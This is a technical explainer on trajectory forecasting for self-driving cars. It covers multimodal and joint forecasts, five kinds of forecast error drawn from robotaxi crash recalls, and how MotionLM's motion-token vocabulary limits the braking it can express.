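# Forecasting the Paths of Other Road Users for Self-Driving Cars: Motion Tokens, Forecast Errors and Safety Assurance

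## What a forecaster does in a self-driving car

In a self-driving car, software does all of the driving, with nobody at the wheel. It finds the car's position on the road, detects the traffic around it, chooses a path, and works the steering, throttle and brakes. Choosing a path is hard partly because other road users move while the car is travelling along it. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 110 metres in eight seconds, and everyone else will have moved in that time. So the software includes a forecaster, which predicts the future paths of road agents. Road agents are all road users other than the self-driving car itself, such as cars, buses, cyclists and pedestrians.

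Sensors cannot measure intentions, so an automated vehicle must act on uncertain inferences from other people's motion, the context and the traffic rules, as Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*. Traffic rules are an imperfect guide because drivers break them. In *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) point out that a forecaster has to allow for drivers who speed, turn from the wrong lane, ignore stop signs and run red lights.

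### From sensors to steering

Engineers usually describe the driving software as a chain of four parts. Perception turns the signals from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects with positions, sizes and speeds. The forecaster uses that list to predict the objects' likely paths. The planner rules out paths for the car that would lead to a collision and chooses among the rest. Control converts the chosen path into steering, throttle and braking. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publicly describes its cars in much the same way, but adds an earlier step in which it maps a new area in detail, including kerbs and crosswalks.

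The boundaries between perception, forecasting and planning have become less clear. In early 2025, Abdel Madjid and colleagues described Waymo's forecaster as a module between perception and planning, in contrast to Tesla's single network fed by camera images. By December, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) described a design between these two, in which the last stage of one large model predicts the behaviour of other road users and also generates paths for the car itself. A separate layer on board then checks those paths. Tsui's slides in *ML at Waymo* (2026) list "agent predictions" beside "driving actions" among that model's outputs. Engineers judging safety can compare explicit forecasts with what happened next, but a network that maps images straight to steering may not provide any.

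The inputs vary less. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, a Waymo report by Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), the model receives each agent's recent track, meaning its position, heading, velocity and dimensions at each time step. It also receives the recent states of the traffic lights and a road graph, which describes the shape of the road as short line segments with types and directions. The tracks and traffic light states come from perception, so a pedestrian whom perception misses gets no forecast.

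For each agent, a forecaster usually outputs perhaps six possible paths, each with a probability. A path is a sequence of positions reaching about eight seconds ahead.

### Why one path is not enough

Suppose car B is approaching a T-junction where it can turn left or right, and its track so far fits both turns equally well. Each distinct possible future is called a mode and has a probability. Here the modes are "turns left" and "turns right", each with probability 0.5.

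Now suppose B is equally likely to end up 20 metres to the left or 20 metres to the right of the junction, and an engineer trains a forecaster to predict one end point with the smallest expected squared error. If it predicts left, its error is zero half the time and 40 metres the other half, so its average squared error is 800 square metres. If it predicts the middle, its error is always 20 metres, so the average is 400 square metres. Training therefore favours the middle, which is the wall opposite the junction. In general, the single prediction that minimises expected squared error is the probability-weighted mean of the possible end points, which may not lie on a road.

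A forecaster that predicts only one path can end up predicting the average of several possible paths. In *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks*, Cui, Radosavljevic and colleagues (2018) showed an example with a car nearing a junction. Uber's one-path network predicted roughly the mean of going straight and turning right, while their two-mode network predicted both paths and rated the right turn slightly more likely. Three time steps later the car had kept going straight, and the predicted probability of the right turn had dropped sharply. In *MultiPath*, Chai, Sapp and colleagues (2019) built an artificial three-way junction where the paths had known probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. A one-path model predicted the mean path, with an uncertainty that grew as the roads diverged, while a three-mode model learned the right probabilities.

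### Marginal, joint and conditional forecasts

A pedestrian, P, is at the kerb of the left-hand road, about to use the crossing there. A marginal forecast covers one agent, whatever the others do. Here it might give B a 0.5 probability of turning left and P a 0.5 probability of stepping out. A joint forecast assigns probabilities to combinations of their actions. The numbers here are invented, but the pattern is typical, since pedestrians avoid walking in front of cars and drivers avoid hitting them.

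| Outcome | Joint forecast | Product of the two marginal forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| B turns left, P steps out | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| B turns left, P waits | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| B turns right, P steps out | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| B turns right, P waits | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Both marginal forecasts are correct, but multiplying them gives a near-collision a 25% probability when its actual probability is 5%. In *From Marginal to Joint Predictions*, Konstantinidis, Dallari Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) describe how a car using such forecasts may brake needlessly hard, drive too cautiously, or carry out an unsafe plan because its assumptions were wrong.

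Joint forecasts take more computation. With K modes for each of N agents there are K to the power N combinations, so six modes for eight agents make about 1.7 million. *Scene Transformer* (2021) avoids enumerating them by training one network to output whole-scene futures directly. Another method needs less computation because it keeps only the combinations with the highest product of marginal probabilities, but that product assumes the agents move independently, which is the mistake in the right-hand column. In *MotionLM*, Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023) at Waymo found that when they stopped their model from exchanging information between agents during the forecast, its predicted paths ran into each other 38 per cent more often.

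A conditional forecast predicts what one agent will do given what another does. In the table, the probability that P waits given that B turns left is 0.45 / 0.5, or 0.9. Seff and colleagues show a real case in which a pedestrian's most likely path, considered alone, crossed the road, but the most likely path given a vehicle's turn was to yield. For a planner, the useful condition is the car's own plan. Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, phrase the query as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" They also use the gap between the conditional and marginal forecasts to measure influence. If supplying A's plan leaves the forecast for B unchanged, A has no effect on B, and the software can use its computing time on other agents.

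Conditioning a forecast on the self-driving car's whole future can make a dangerous plan look safe. Suppose the self-driving car is stopped behind another car. In recordings, the rear car moves off when the front car does, so a forecaster told that the self-driving car will move forward will predict that the front car moves forward too. In reality, the self-driving car would drive into the back of it. Seff and colleagues avoid this by letting each step of a forecast depend only on what agents have done up to then. On their data, conditioning on the whole future improved the main accuracy measure by 8.2 per cent over marginal forecasts, compared with 3.7 per cent for the step-by-step version, but the extra gain came largely from predictions that make no sense as reactions.

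### How forecasters represented paths before tokens

The first deployed systems extended an agent's current motion with a physical model such as a Kalman filter, which estimates position and speed from noisy measurements. Cui and colleagues report that this works over short horizons but gets worse over longer ones because it ignores roads, rules and other agents. Their filter's predictions six seconds ahead were off by 10.6 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres for a neural network that predicted a single path. To avoid the averaging problem, they had the network output several paths and trained only the one closest to what happened, so each path came to specialise in one manoeuvre. But when Chai and colleagues tried a similar scheme with five paths on their artificial junction, only one or two stayed in use.

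*MultiPath* (2019) fixes the modes before training by clustering recorded paths into a set of anchor paths. The network gives each anchor a probability, which represents what the agent intends. It also predicts an offset from the anchor and a Gaussian spread at every time step, which represent how the agent carries out that intent. The forecast is a mixture of Gaussians, so the probability density of a path is the sum, over all anchors, of the anchor's probability times the Gaussian densities of the path's points. The network produces the forecast in one pass, and a planner can use it to compute the risk in any patch of road directly. *MultiPath++* (2021) explains that in any given scene most preset anchors are irrelevant, so the model needs a great many of them; Tolstaya and colleagues used 287. *MultiPath++* learns its anchors during training instead.

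MotionLM represents a path without anchors, as a sequence of motion tokens, which are short movements from a finite list. It finds its modes by sampling many complete futures and grouping them. Four years earlier, Chai and colleagues had argued against sampling in safety-critical systems because the results vary from run to run and it is hard to know how many samples are needed to estimate the chance that a pedestrian will jaywalk.

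### The Waymo Open Motion Dataset

Researchers train MotionLM and many other forecasters on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and compare them on its benchmark. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced the dataset, which holds about 104,000 recorded scenes of 20 seconds each, 574 hours in all, from six US cities. The scenes yield about 1.1 million nine-second examples, in which the forecaster receives the first second and has to predict the other eight. Earlier datasets required predictions of only three to six seconds. Entrants submit up to six weighted paths, either for single agents (vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists) or jointly for a pair that interacts.

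Ettinger and colleagues built this dataset for Waymo by searching a much larger store of driving for situations such as merges, unprotected turns and close passes, favouring agents that do not drive straight at a steady speed. The dataset is therefore a good test of difficult cases, but left turns are probably more common in it than on the road, and a forecaster trained on it may overestimate how likely they are. The tracks are also cleaner than those a car can produce for itself, because the labelling software ran offline and could use later frames to correct earlier ones. The dataset is small by company standards. Baniodeh and colleagues trained on 447,000 hours of driving, nearly 800 times as much.

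### Five kinds of error

A forecast for B and P can go wrong in five ways, which call for different repairs.

The forecaster may have a *missing mode*, as when B turns left and no forecast included a left turn. *Mode Collapse Happens* (Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues, 2025) studied pairs of cars with crossing paths and checked at each time step which car could still go first. AgentFormer, a forecaster that outputs five joint futures, lacked one of the still-possible orders in 69.8 per cent of time steps, though the order that actually occurred was among its five futures 89.3 per cent of the time. Newer models still make errors on rare manoeuvres, and *UniMotion* (2026) reports failures on sudden turns and U-turns.

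With a *wrong probability*, the forecast includes the left turn but gives it 0.05 when it should be 0.5. A single case cannot reveal this error, because events with a probability of 0.05 do happen. It shows only over many cases, when events forecast at 0.05 happen half the time.

*Wrong timing* means the forecast has the right path but the wrong moment, as when B turns left two seconds earlier than forecast. Timing errors are a large part of ordinary forecast error. Six seconds ahead, the one-path network of Cui and colleagues was off by 3.9 metres along the direction of travel but by only 0.7 metres to the side.

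An *ignored interaction* is a set of forecasts that are each plausible but can't all happen, such as B turning left through the spot where P is walking. Errors about who goes first often belong in this category too. In 4 of the 41 pairs of road users that Hugenholtz and colleagues examined, AgentFormer's top forecast had the wrong order even at the last moment when both orders were possible. In 2 of those 4, none of its five forecasts had the right order. The sample is small, though it includes every such pair in the validation data they used.

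The last kind of error is *motion the model cannot express*. If no preset anchor resembles a U-turn, or the longest motion token is shorter than the distance a speeding car covers in one step, the output format cannot represent that motion. More training data will not help, although it might well supply a missing mode.

### Why the direction of an error matters

If the self-driving car is coming along the left-hand road, B's left turn would cut across its path. Wrongly forecasting a left turn would make the car brake needlessly, while wrongly forecasting a right turn may cause a crash, even though the two errors can be the same size in metres. *Risk-Aware Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Under Safety-Critical Scenarios* (2024) separately counts the hazardous kind of error, in which a collision is forecast as a non-collision.

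This asymmetry is hard to measure. *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (Ivanovic and Pavone, 2021) simulated a head-on meeting and compared two forecasts of the other vehicle with identical distance errors, one veering into the car's path and one veering away. It weighted errors by how sensitive the planner's cost function was to each forecast. The sensitivity was 0.90 for the forecast that veered in and 0.21 for the one that veered away. But the formula adds weight only where a forecast's sensitivity exceeds that of the true path, which was 0.57. It therefore adds weight to the false alarm but none to the falsely reassuring forecast, which is the more dangerous error here.

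*Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) takes the more direct approach of assigning one penalty to a missed collision and another to a false alarm, with a ratio of ten to one as an illustration. At that ratio, if p is the probability of a collision, the car should brake when 10p exceeds 1 − p, or when p is above 1/11, about 9 per cent. Forecasting 60 per cent when the true probability is 50 doesn't change the decision, but forecasting 5 per cent when it is 15 keeps the car from braking. Ten to one is surely too low when the other road user is a pedestrian. At a thousand to one, the threshold falls to about 0.1 per cent, and a forecast of six weighted paths can represent few futures that rare.

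## Listing the hazards from crashes in which the forecast was wrong

Anyone who builds or evaluates a forecaster needs to know which rare outcomes to look for, and crashes are a good place to start. For each crash, an engineer can record the scene, the forecast, what happened instead, the harm, the company's fix and the type of error, then generalize the entry to cover similar scenes.

Most of the public evidence is in recall filings. A US company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles or driving software has to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and describe the defect, the events that revealed it and the remedy. For a robotaxi the remedy is normally a software update, and in the recalls below the company had installed it before filing. The first case, a death in Arizona, has a much fuller record because federal accident investigators examined it.

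### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car running Uber's driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car had been travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) and hit her at 39 mph. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the car's recordings, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline of the software's labels and forecasts for her.

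| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
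| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and in its way |

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and a goal that depended on its label. The normal goal for a vehicle or bicycle in a lane was to travel along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's previous positions. Calculating a velocity takes at least two positions, so after every change the software had no data showing that the woman was walking towards the car's lane.

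The software could forecast someone crossing away from a crosswalk, but only by extending their velocity, and only if it had continuously labelled them a pedestrian. It never labelled this woman a pedestrian. The error was therefore a missing mode, because the rules for vehicles, bicycles and unknown objects never produced her path, although the output format could express it.

The crash might have been avoided despite the wrong forecast if other protections had worked. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held back the brakes for one second, because Uber was worried about false alarms. It then planned only a gentle slowdown, since the hardest braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent the crash. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own automatic emergency braking. The NTSB named the test driver's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and listed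 Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond.

Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes and to consider that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. It also stopped holding back the brakes and left Volvo's emergency braking on. When Uber simulated the crash with newer software, the car recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross and braked in time. Because Uber ran the simulation itself and tested only one known scene, the result is good evidence that it fixed this fault but weak evidence about other faults.

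Uber could have listed this hazard before the crash. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Drivers told the investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained them for it with motorised dummies. Comparing the training scenarios with the forecaster's list of goals would have shown that the list left out these crossings.

Forecasters trained on data have no such table of goals, but they can still lose an agent's history. If the perception system splits a pedestrian's track in two, the second track starts with no history, and the forecaster has to predict her direction from only her label and surroundings.

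### Vehicles that move in two parts

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus that had two sections connected by a flexible joint. As the bus pulled out from a stop in front of the car, its rear section hid the front one. The bus then slowed down. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software inferred that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow, so the car braked too late.

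Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* reports that the impact was at about 10 mph and caused minor damage to the car's front fender and no injuries. The software accounted for the bus's ability to bend and predicted the rear section's motion from the front section's, which is a reasonable way to predict where the rear of a bus will go in a turn. But the two sections are joined, so when the rear one slows, the front one must be slowing too. The rear section was in plain view, yet the software failed to use its motion to correct the estimate of the front section's motion.

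The forecast had the bus in the correct lane, going the correct way, but was wrong about when it would slow down. This error is best labelled wrong timing, although a forecast that assigned zero probability to the bus stopping would also count as a missing mode. Cruise traced the fault to a software release of 12 January, which shows that a new release can introduce a hazard the previous one did not have. The company had updated all 300 affected vehicles by 25 March, two days after the crash.

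The second case involved a pickup truck in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck in the central turning lane was pulling it backwards and at an angle, so part of the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right. A Waymo car behind it in that lane hit the pickup. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both impacts were at low relative speed and caused no injuries. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to an incorrect prediction of the towed vehicle's motion and covers 444 vehicles. Waymo installed the fix between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024.

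Vehicles usually travel in the direction their bodies point, and towed vehicles usually line up behind the vehicle pulling them. The pickup did neither. Waymo mentions both its persistent angle and its failure to track behind the tow truck, which suggests that the software relied on one or both assumptions. If the forecaster's output format could not describe a vehicle moving at a fixed angle to its own body, the hazard was motion the model cannot express, but if the format could describe it and the forecaster never predicted it, the hazard was a missing mode. An engineer with access to the model could tell which by trying to write the pickup's recorded path in that format.

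The second collision also matters for estimating how often a hazard occurs. Both Waymo cars ran the same software and met the same scene, so the second crash was close to certain once that car came up behind the pickup in the same lane. Two human drivers who hit the same pickup would have made separate mistakes. Counting the Waymo crashes as two independent rare events would misjudge both how rare the scene is and how reliably the software fails in it.

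### Forecasts of a conflict that did not happen

On 3 June 2022 a driverless Cruise car was making an unprotected left turn, across oncoming traffic without a green arrow. An oncoming car was travelling at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. The Cruise car's software predicted that the other car would turn right, into the road the Cruise car was entering, and the Cruise car braked hard mid-turn. The other car left the turning lane, went straight on and hit the Cruise car's right rear side.

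Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) covers 80 vehicles. Cruise reported one crash in which the forecast was wrong in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns, but a single crash gives only a rough estimate of the true rate. It did not report whether anyone was hurt. After the crash, Cruise stopped its cars from making these turns and reduced the area where they drove. It gradually resumed the turns after releasing new software on 6 July. Cruise said this software would have chosen a path that avoided the collision.

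The forecast probably included the straight path but gave it too low a probability. Going straight on from a turning lane is illegal but common enough that a forecaster should give it some probability, and the Cruise car behaved as if the right turn were nearly certain. Cruise did not say whether the forecast left out the straight path altogether, which would make the error a missing mode. The oncoming car's speed was evidence against the turn. A right turn with a radius of 10 metres at 40 mph would need a sideways acceleration of about 3.3 g, and ordinary tyres manage roughly 1 g, so the other driver would have had to brake hard before turning. The strength of that evidence depends on how far the oncoming car was from the junction, which Cruise did not report.

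A crash in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025 involved a similar false expectation. An empty robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, hit a passenger car, and no one was injured. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes the hazard as a car that edges out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stops, while the robotaxi is travelling at more than 40 mph. The software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the lane, and plan the robotaxi's path accordingly. Carrier Management (2025) reported that the robotaxi braked hard but could not avoid the car.

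Whether a forecast is cautious depends on the plan built on it. A forecast that a car will pull out can give the planner a reason to slow down, but here it led to a crash, apparently because the planner chose a path that was safe only if the other car kept moving. Zoox did not describe that path, which may have led through the space that the other car would have left empty.

This crash is the clearest example of a wrong probability among the five, because Zoox itself identified the excess confidence as the fault. A planner has reason to prepare for both outcomes if the forecaster gives 0.6 to pulling out and 0.4 to stopping, but almost no reason to prepare for a stop if it gives 0.99 to pulling out.

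The problem probably appeared only above 40 mph because a faster car has less room to recover when the forecast changes. At a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 13 metres to stop from 30 mph and 29 metres from 45 mph. Zoox stopped all its driverless cars after the crash. After simulations showed that the fault occurred only above 40 mph, it let them back onto slower routes, and by 17 April it had updated all 270 vehicles. Like Cruise with its left turns, Zoox could keep part of its service running because it knew which conditions triggered the hazard.

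### Braking that causes the crash

In the Tempe crash and the crashes behind the bus and the pickup, the software reacted too little or too late. The Cruise car in the left turn over-reacted, braking for a forecast right turn that did not happen. Two other recalls, both for unnecessary braking, are also largely cases of over-reaction.

Zoox's recall 25E-019 followed two crashes in April 2024 in which motorcycles ran into the back of its test cars. In San Francisco, a motorcycle riding between lanes came up quickly behind the test car, moving from left to right. Zoox acknowledged that its software "incorrectly anticipated a collision" and braked unnecessarily hard, which is a forecasting error, most likely a wrong probability. In Las Vegas, the car braked too hard for a cyclist beside it while a motorcyclist was trying to overtake. According to Claims Journal (2025), this second fault can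 occur when a cyclist is in or near an adjacent crosswalk just after the robotaxi's light has turned green. The forecaster may have overestimated the chance that the cyclist would ride out, or the planner may have braked too hard for a small risk that the forecaster had estimated correctly. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025) lists 258 affected vehicles.

Cruise's recall 24E-067 covered its whole US fleet of 1,194 vehicles, which could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist suddenly approached from behind. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) gives three possible causes. The software might wrongly predict the path of the road user behind, the sensors might become less precise at such short range, or the software might react wrongly to something ahead. Only the first is a forecasting error. Cruise identified eight collisions that might be related, but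 did not say how many were due to each cause. The recall belongs on a list of over-reactions but is weak evidence about forecasters.

Over-reaction is hard to dismiss as a hazard because people have been injured. NHTSA's *PE24015 Close Resume* (2025) concluded that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions, all with vulnerable road users, three of whom were injured. NHTSA's *PE22014 Close Resume* (2024) counted ten crashes to which Cruise cars had contributed by braking hard, four of them with injured vulnerable road users. Together these account for seven injuries, while the bus, pickup and driveway crashes caused none. NHTSA also reviewed 7,632 hard-braking events by Cruise cars, but it selected them by measures such as the rate of deceleration, whether or not the braking was justified, so the total is a poor measure of how often the software was wrong.

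A fixed penalty for a false alarm is therefore too simple. Unnecessary braking on an empty road makes a passenger a little uncomfortable, but with a motorcycle close behind it can injure the rider. Uber delayed braking for a second to avoid unnecessary braking, but this removed a protection when the danger was real. After Uber dropped the delay, it told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

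### What the filings leave out

Companies write their own recall filings and have an interest in how the events sound, and the wording is partly the result of negotiation. Cruise said that in its left-turn crash the software had chosen between two risks and picked the one less likely to end in a serious collision, and that the police had found the other driver mostly at fault. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) adds that NHTSA had suggested the recall notice and that Cruise filed it "in deference to the agency's position". Zoox told NHTSA that in its preliminary view neither of its braking problems was a defect, and Cruise disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion on hard braking.

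The filings also contain little about the model. For the left turn, the bus and the pickup, the companies entered "NR", meaning not reported, as the cause. Zoox filled in the field but mostly repeated the wording of its defect description. None of the filings includes the forecaster's probabilities, the number of paths it produced or the type of model, so outsiders can't tell whether any of these forecasters used motion tokens. The labels for the five kinds of error are therefore inferences from a few sentences, and they are best supported for Tempe and the driveway.

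An engineer collecting cases also has to leave out many recent recalls of driving software, because they involve serious hazards that better forecasts of other road users' movements would not remove. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane. NHTSA (2026) described another Waymo recall, of 3,871 units, over cars that could enter closed construction zones on freeways. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) concerns a perception fault that might keep a nearly stationary robotaxi from detecting a person lying right beside it.

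### How often test drivers blame the forecast

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report each year on disengagements, the occasions when the test driver took over or the software gave up control. Disengagements are more common than crashes, so they provide a larger set of data. Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024), in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, sorted the 14,778 reports for 2022 and 2023 by cause for the US Department of Transportation. Among reports with a known cause, forecasting was the most common, at about 24 per cent, followed by planning at 21 per cent, and perception and hardware or software faults at 17 per cent each.

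The ranking depends heavily on one company. Apple filed 73 per cent of the reports in 2022 and 49 per cent in 2023, and Khan and colleagues attribute 25 per cent of its 2022 reports and 60 per cent of its 2023 reports to forecasting. Apple therefore accounts for about 3,400 of the 3,514 forecasting reports, or 97 per cent. Forecasting accounts for only about 2 per cent of the other companies' reports. Waymo attributed nearly all of its 163 disengagements in 2022 to control or perception. Zoox attributed about half of its disengagements to forecasting, but it filed only 25 reports in the two years.

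The descriptions also give little detail. California supplied no categories, so each company used its own phrases, and only 4 per cent of the descriptions were distinct. Companies also apply different thresholds. Waymo replays takeovers in simulation and disregards those in which nothing bad would have happened, while other companies told their drivers to take over whenever in doubt. An earlier study of reports from 2014 to 2018, summarised by Khan and colleagues, ranked planning first but had no category for forecasting. I would not use the 24 per cent to decide how much effort to spend on forecasting. The figure does not help in choosing between hazards either, because all the forecasting reports share the same description, an incorrect estimate of another road user's behaviour or path.

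### Turning incidents into a list

To derive a hazard from an incident, the engineer identifies the assumption that failed and drops details such as the street, the make of bus and the date. The hazard is a condition that could recur, such as one part of a vehicle hiding another part whose motion the forecaster has to infer. The last column below suggests similar scenes to look for in recorded driving. No company reported these scenes.

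| Hazard | Incident | Likely kind of error | Similar scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception changes an agent's label or breaks its track, and the forecaster loses its past motion | Tempe, 2018 | Missing mode | Wheelchair users, people pushing carts, a child who reappears from behind a van |
| A pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | Tempe, 2018 | Missing mode | Runners, groups, people leaving a stopped bus |
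| One part of a vehicle hides another | Articulated bus, 2023 | Wrong timing | Lorries with trailers, trams, cars towing caravans |
| A vehicle moves at an angle to its own body | Towed pickup, 2023 | Motion the model cannot express, or missing mode | Skidding cars, badly aligned trailers |
| A driver ignores the rule for the lane | Left turn, 2022 | Wrong probability, or missing mode | Left turns from a through lane, wrong-way driving |
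| An agent starts to enter the road and stops | Driveway, 2025 | Wrong probability | A pedestrian who steps back onto the kerb, a car edging out of a side street |
| A motorcycle or bicycle approaches fast from behind | Hard-braking recalls, 2024 and 2025 | Wrong probability | Riders passing between lanes, electric bicycles |

Each entry also needs a severity rating based on the worst harm the error could plausibly cause. The bus crash damaged a fender at 10 mph, but the same error at 40 mph could kill someone. The driveway crash injured no one, but the robotaxi was empty and could have been carrying passengers.

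The frequency of each hazard is harder to determine. The left-turn filing gives a count of comparable turns, and Cruise reported more than a million driverless miles before the bus crash. Waymo called its towing scene exceptionally rare without giving a number. An engineer can get a better estimate by searching the company's driving logs for the hazardous condition, because cars encounter far more people who start to cross and then stop than they hit.

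A list drawn only from crashes will miss hazards that have not yet caused one. Khan and colleagues describe an analysis of a generic robotaxi design that found 42 hazards, partly through a hazard and operability study, which applies a fixed set of guide words to each function of the vehicle. The five kinds of error can serve as guide words for a forecaster. For a cyclist, an analyst might use "wrong timing" to identify sudden braking for a pothole and "ignored interaction" to identify swinging out to pass another cyclist. None of the five crashes is a clear case of an ignored interaction, so a list drawn only from them would omit that kind of error.

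## Turning motion into tokens and checking what the vocabulary can express

Unlike text, which already consists of words from a finite list, a car's path is a continuous curve. Before training a forecaster to predict the next token, an engineer has to choose a vocabulary, which is a list of short movements, and a tokenizer, which is a rule for representing recorded paths as sequences of those movements. These choices determine which motions the forecaster can express.

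MotionLM's tokenizer is a good one to study first because Seff and colleagues published its settings and Baniodeh and colleagues used the same scheme in Waymo's 2025 scaling study.

### MotionLM's tokenizer step by step

The tokenizer first gives each road agent its own pair of axes, with the origin at the agent's position and the x axis pointing along its heading at the moment of the forecast. The axes stay fixed for the whole forecast, even if the agent turns.

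Next, the tokenizer takes the agent's position every half second and measures the displacement between consecutive positions, separately along x and y. Eight seconds give 16 displacements. Each can range from −18 to 18 metres, which allows speeds up to 36 m/s (about 130 km/h) along each axis and covers more than 99 per cent of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The tokenizer divides this range into 128 bins, each about 0.28 metres wide.

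With 128 bins on each axis, there are 16,384 possible combinations at every step. Because speeds change little in half a second, the tokenizer records only how many bins the displacement has moved on each axis since the previous step. Seff and colleagues call this a "Verlet" step, after a method in physics simulation that computes the next position from the last two. They found that 13 values per axis, from six bins down to six bins up, were enough, which gives 13 × 13 = 169 tokens. The middle token, with no change on either axis, repeats the previous movement.

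Finally, a greedy search picks one token per time step without looking ahead. It starts from where the previous tokens have put the agent and chooses the token that lands closest to the next true position. For a car travelling at a steady 12 m/s, or 6 metres per step, the nearest bin centre is 6.05 metres. If the tokenizer rounded every displacement separately, the error would grow by almost 5 centimetres a step and reach 0.75 metres after eight seconds. The greedy search corrects this drift by occasionally picking the next bin down, so the error never exceeds half a bin, or 14 centimetres.

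Pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles all share the 169 tokens. For a vehicle, 14 centimetres hardly matters, but one bin is a difference of 0.56 m/s in speed, which is large next to a walking pace of 1.4 m/s. With an even number of equal bins, no bin is centred on zero, so with this layout the tokenizer represents a person standing still as moving 14 centimetres forward and back. Seff and colleagues suspect that coarse tokens may help the forecaster by hiding small errors that would otherwise build up from step to step, but they did not test this directly.

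### A car that brakes harder than the tokens allow

The figure of 99 per cent concerns speed, and the Verlet step separately limits changes in speed. A one-bin reduction shortens the next displacement by 0.28 metres, which slows the car by 0.56 m/s over half a second, a deceleration of about 1.1 m/s². Six bins give 6.75 m/s², the hardest braking the tokens can express along one axis. A car with good tyres on a dry road can brake at about 9 m/s².

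Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s brakes at 9 m/s² and stops after 22.2 metres. The figures below are calculated from the paper's published settings and do not appear in the paper. They assume 128 equal bins, with each displacement rounded to the centre of its bin.

| Time (s) | True position (m) | Change of bin | Position spelled by the tokens (m) | Tokens ahead by (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.9 | −4 | 8.9 | 0.0 |
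| 1.0 | 15.5 | −6 | 16.0 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 19.9 | −6 | 21.5 | 1.6 |
| 2.0 | 22.0 | −6 | 25.3 | 3.3 |
| 2.5 | 22.2 | −6 | 27.4 | 5.2 |
| 3.0 | 22.2 | −6 | 27.8 | 5.6 |
| 3.5 | 22.2 | −6 | 26.6 | 4.4 |
| 4.0 | 22.2 | −6 | 23.6 | 1.4 |
| 4.5 | 22.2 | +6 | 22.4 | 0.1 |
| 5.0 | 22.2 | +4 | 22.2 | 0.0 |

The token path runs 5.6 metres past the true stopping point, more than the length of most cars. It then reverses at up to 6 m/s, because plain greedy search keeps choosing tokens that close the gap and its range includes negative displacements. With a bin centred on zero, the overshoot would be about 6.5 metres.

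Part of the overshoot comes from the search, not the ceiling. In the first half second the car covers only 1.1 metres less than it would have at constant speed, so the search picks a change of four bins, which matches the car's position almost exactly, and leaves two bins of braking unused. An encoder that looked ahead could use all six from the start. It would place the car about 0.6 metres too far back for the first second, but the final overshoot would shrink to 2.4 metres.

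Such an overshoot is falsely reassuring, because a self-driving car behind the braking car would receive a forecast with several metres of free road that will not exist. This is the best forecast the greedy spelling allows, since it assumes that the forecaster predicts every token correctly. The forecaster also learns from the spelled paths, so in its few training examples of emergency braking, the cars stop late and roll backwards.

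The acceleration limit also depends on the car's direction. The axes are fixed when the forecast begins, so if the car has since turned 45 degrees, its braking uses both axes at once and the limit along its path rises to about 9.5 m/s². The vocabulary can therefore express some emergency stops at the end of a turn that it can't express on a straight road.

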